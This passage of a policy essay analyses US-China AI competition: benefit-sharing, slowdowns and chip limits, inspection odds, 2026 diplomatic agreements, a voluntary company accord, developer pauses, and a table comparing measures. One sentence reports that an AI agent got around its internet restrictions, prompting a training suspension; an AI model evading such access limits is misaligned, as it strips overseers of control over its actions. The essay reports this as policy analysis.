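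The main problem is that a winner could stop sharing. Mueller says rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Such rewards give the recipient a reason to keep a deal, but a state with a decisive advantage would have no such reason. That state could prove its good faith by handing over something it couldn't take back, such as a copy of its best model. This would reduce a rival's fear, but it would also advance the rival's programme and give it a system that neither government might be able to control.

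Coming second may also be less bad than it seems. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the benefits of finishing first would only begin at that point, and that accidents and misuse would offset some of them. A country that managed these risks better could overtake one that reached advanced AI earlier. For example, if the leader gains 10 units of benefit a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents, a rival that starts a year later with the same gains but loses only 1 would catch up three years after the leader started, and then move ahead.

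If governments believed this, they would have less reason to cut safety tests or to attack. They could also improve their own position without threatening anybody, by making hospitals, power grids and companies better able to cope with AI failures. The argument depends on states having several years to catch up after the finish line. In a sudden takeoff, a state with a decisive advantage might use it before its accidents had done much cumulative damage.

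### Slowdowns and the chips left over

An agreed slowdown deals with the race directly. Each government has more time to test its systems, and neither gains on the other merely by keeping the agreement. As noted earlier, it also leaves little motive for a preventive attack while it holds. (The conditions under which a mutual pause suits both sides appeared in the earlier section on racing.)

Problems arise if the two sides keep buying chips. In the earlier example, two years of stockpiling cut the time for a decisive run from 12 months to 3. If researchers also cut the required computing in half each year, the run would take about three weeks.

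Shorter runs are much harder to catch. If inspectors have a 30% chance each month of discovering a secret run, they would discover a 12-month run before it finished about 99% of the time, a 3-month run 66% of the time, and a three-week run 23% of the time. Even a discovery might leave only a few days to respond. That would make it more tempting to restart or attack on suspicion alone, while the chips were still in known places.

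A slowdown can make the first year safer but the third more dangerous. It does the most harm if it collapses suddenly, because hardware accumulated over several years would turn a gradual takeoff into a fast one.

Limiting chips as well as training would help. With a fixed stock of chips and no better methods, the decisive run would still take 12 months. If methods kept improving at the rate above, after two years the run would take only 3 months, even without new chips. To keep it at 12 months, the governments would have to halve the computing power available for training every year or limit research into better methods, which inspectors would find very hard to check.

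A chip limit could also require one country to give up more than the other. If the United States had four times as many chips as China, it could finish in 3 months a training run that would take China 12. A pause in training without a chip limit would preserve that advantage, so China would have good reason to demand a limit and the United States would have reason to refuse. American export controls widen the gap and may slow China's build-up in the short run, but Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it can still buy while it tries to develop its own. Chips made in China would be harder for outsiders to count.

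Governments could reduce the risk of a breakout by keeping stored chips in registered sites, dividing them among small clusters that would be slow to connect, or agreeing in advance how to end the pause. They might also resume training in announced steps instead of lifting every limit at once. None of this would protect them against a takeoff driven by a new method that needed very little computing, because any slowdown based on hardware fails in that case.

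### What governments and companies have agreed

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). During the visit they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House used "super intelligence" where Beijing used "AI".

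Neither text defines "incident". An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line. The channel's usefulness in a crisis depends on the answers.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected an exchange of good practice on testing advanced models before their release. Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI, but according to KJZZ the White House did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. It is unclear whether the dialogue met separately that month.

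The Chinese account was more cautious. China's foreign ministry said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. President Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands, according to the same article. The newer understanding seems broader but vaguer. Human control could mean that a commander approves a whole operation once or confirms each strike, and only the second would do much to prevent automated weapons from escalating a battle. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

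China also announced that both sides would draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The phrase is much broader than strategic stability in its narrow sense and appeared alongside promises on drug control. The meeting came days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions.

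A treaty limiting AI looks unlikely any time soon. At the APEC summit, Trump said he opposed any global regulation that might restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future, though he thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for Trump to approve talks. Britain hopes to win support for an AI safety pact at the G20 summit it will host in November 2027, but Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, notes that the pact would need American and Chinese consent.

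The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, covers only companies, and includes no Chinese ones. On 3 December officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and set deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord might prevent some accidents that could alarm a foreign government, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

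Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could warn of an approaching intelligence explosion that satellites would not detect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for such evaluators, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. But China would have little reason to trust reports from evaluators chosen by American companies, and the companies would still decide what to publish.

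Both companies also paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In September it suspended most remaining training and use of its most capable models with outside tools after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. By 17 November it was releasing new models again. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

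These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop quickly after an accident, but weaker evidence that it would stop when a competitor was about to overtake it. A two-week pause uses up little more than a tenth of a four-month lead, and no rival had to pause at the same time.

So far, the United States and China have political understandings with each other but no treaty that limits AI or lets either inspect the other. The promises on auditors, evaluators and pauses apply only to the companies that made them.

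### The measures compared

Hotlines, better tracing of attacks and stronger public infrastructure are sensible first steps because each reduces at least one danger and has little obvious effect on the other. A verified slowdown with limits on chips could do more, but it would require far more trust and inspection than the two governments have accepted.

| Measure | Incentive to attack | Incentive to build up | When it works worst |
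|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening and dispersing AI sites | Lower once the work is finished | May rise, because a laggard can no longer rely on sabotage | Fast takeoff that outpaces construction |
| Protecting infrastructure and retaliatory forces | Lower | Lower, unless the defences also help a first strike | Sudden jump before the protection is ready |
| Threatening retaliation | Lower for open attacks, less so for covert ones | May rise for a laggard, and if the threat needs new weapons | Fast takeoff that leaves the laggard desperate |
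| Preempting a rival's attack | Higher | Higher | Any takeoff |
| Pledges not to attack AI programmes | Slightly lower | Little effect | Fast takeoff that seems to threaten survival |
| Hotlines and tracing of attacks | Lower, especially after accidents | Little effect | Events too fast for people to discuss |
| Human control of military decisions | Lower if both sides comply | Little effect | Fast takeoff that makes human decisions look too slow |
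| Notice of training runs | Lower for false alarms, higher if it reveals a last chance | Could rise or fall | Sudden jump from a new method |
| Counting computing power | Lower if it confirms a limit, higher if it exposes targets | Lower if the limit is credible | Rapid improvement in methods |
| AI cartel | Mixed | Lower if it calms worst-case fears | Sudden jump by one member |
| Sharing benefits | Lower | Lower | Sudden jump that frees the winner from its promises |
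| Slowdown without chip limits | Lower at first, high if either side suspects a restart | Moves from models to chips | Collapse of the pause after chips have piled up |
| Slowdown with chip limits | Lower | Lower | Sudden jump that needs little computing |
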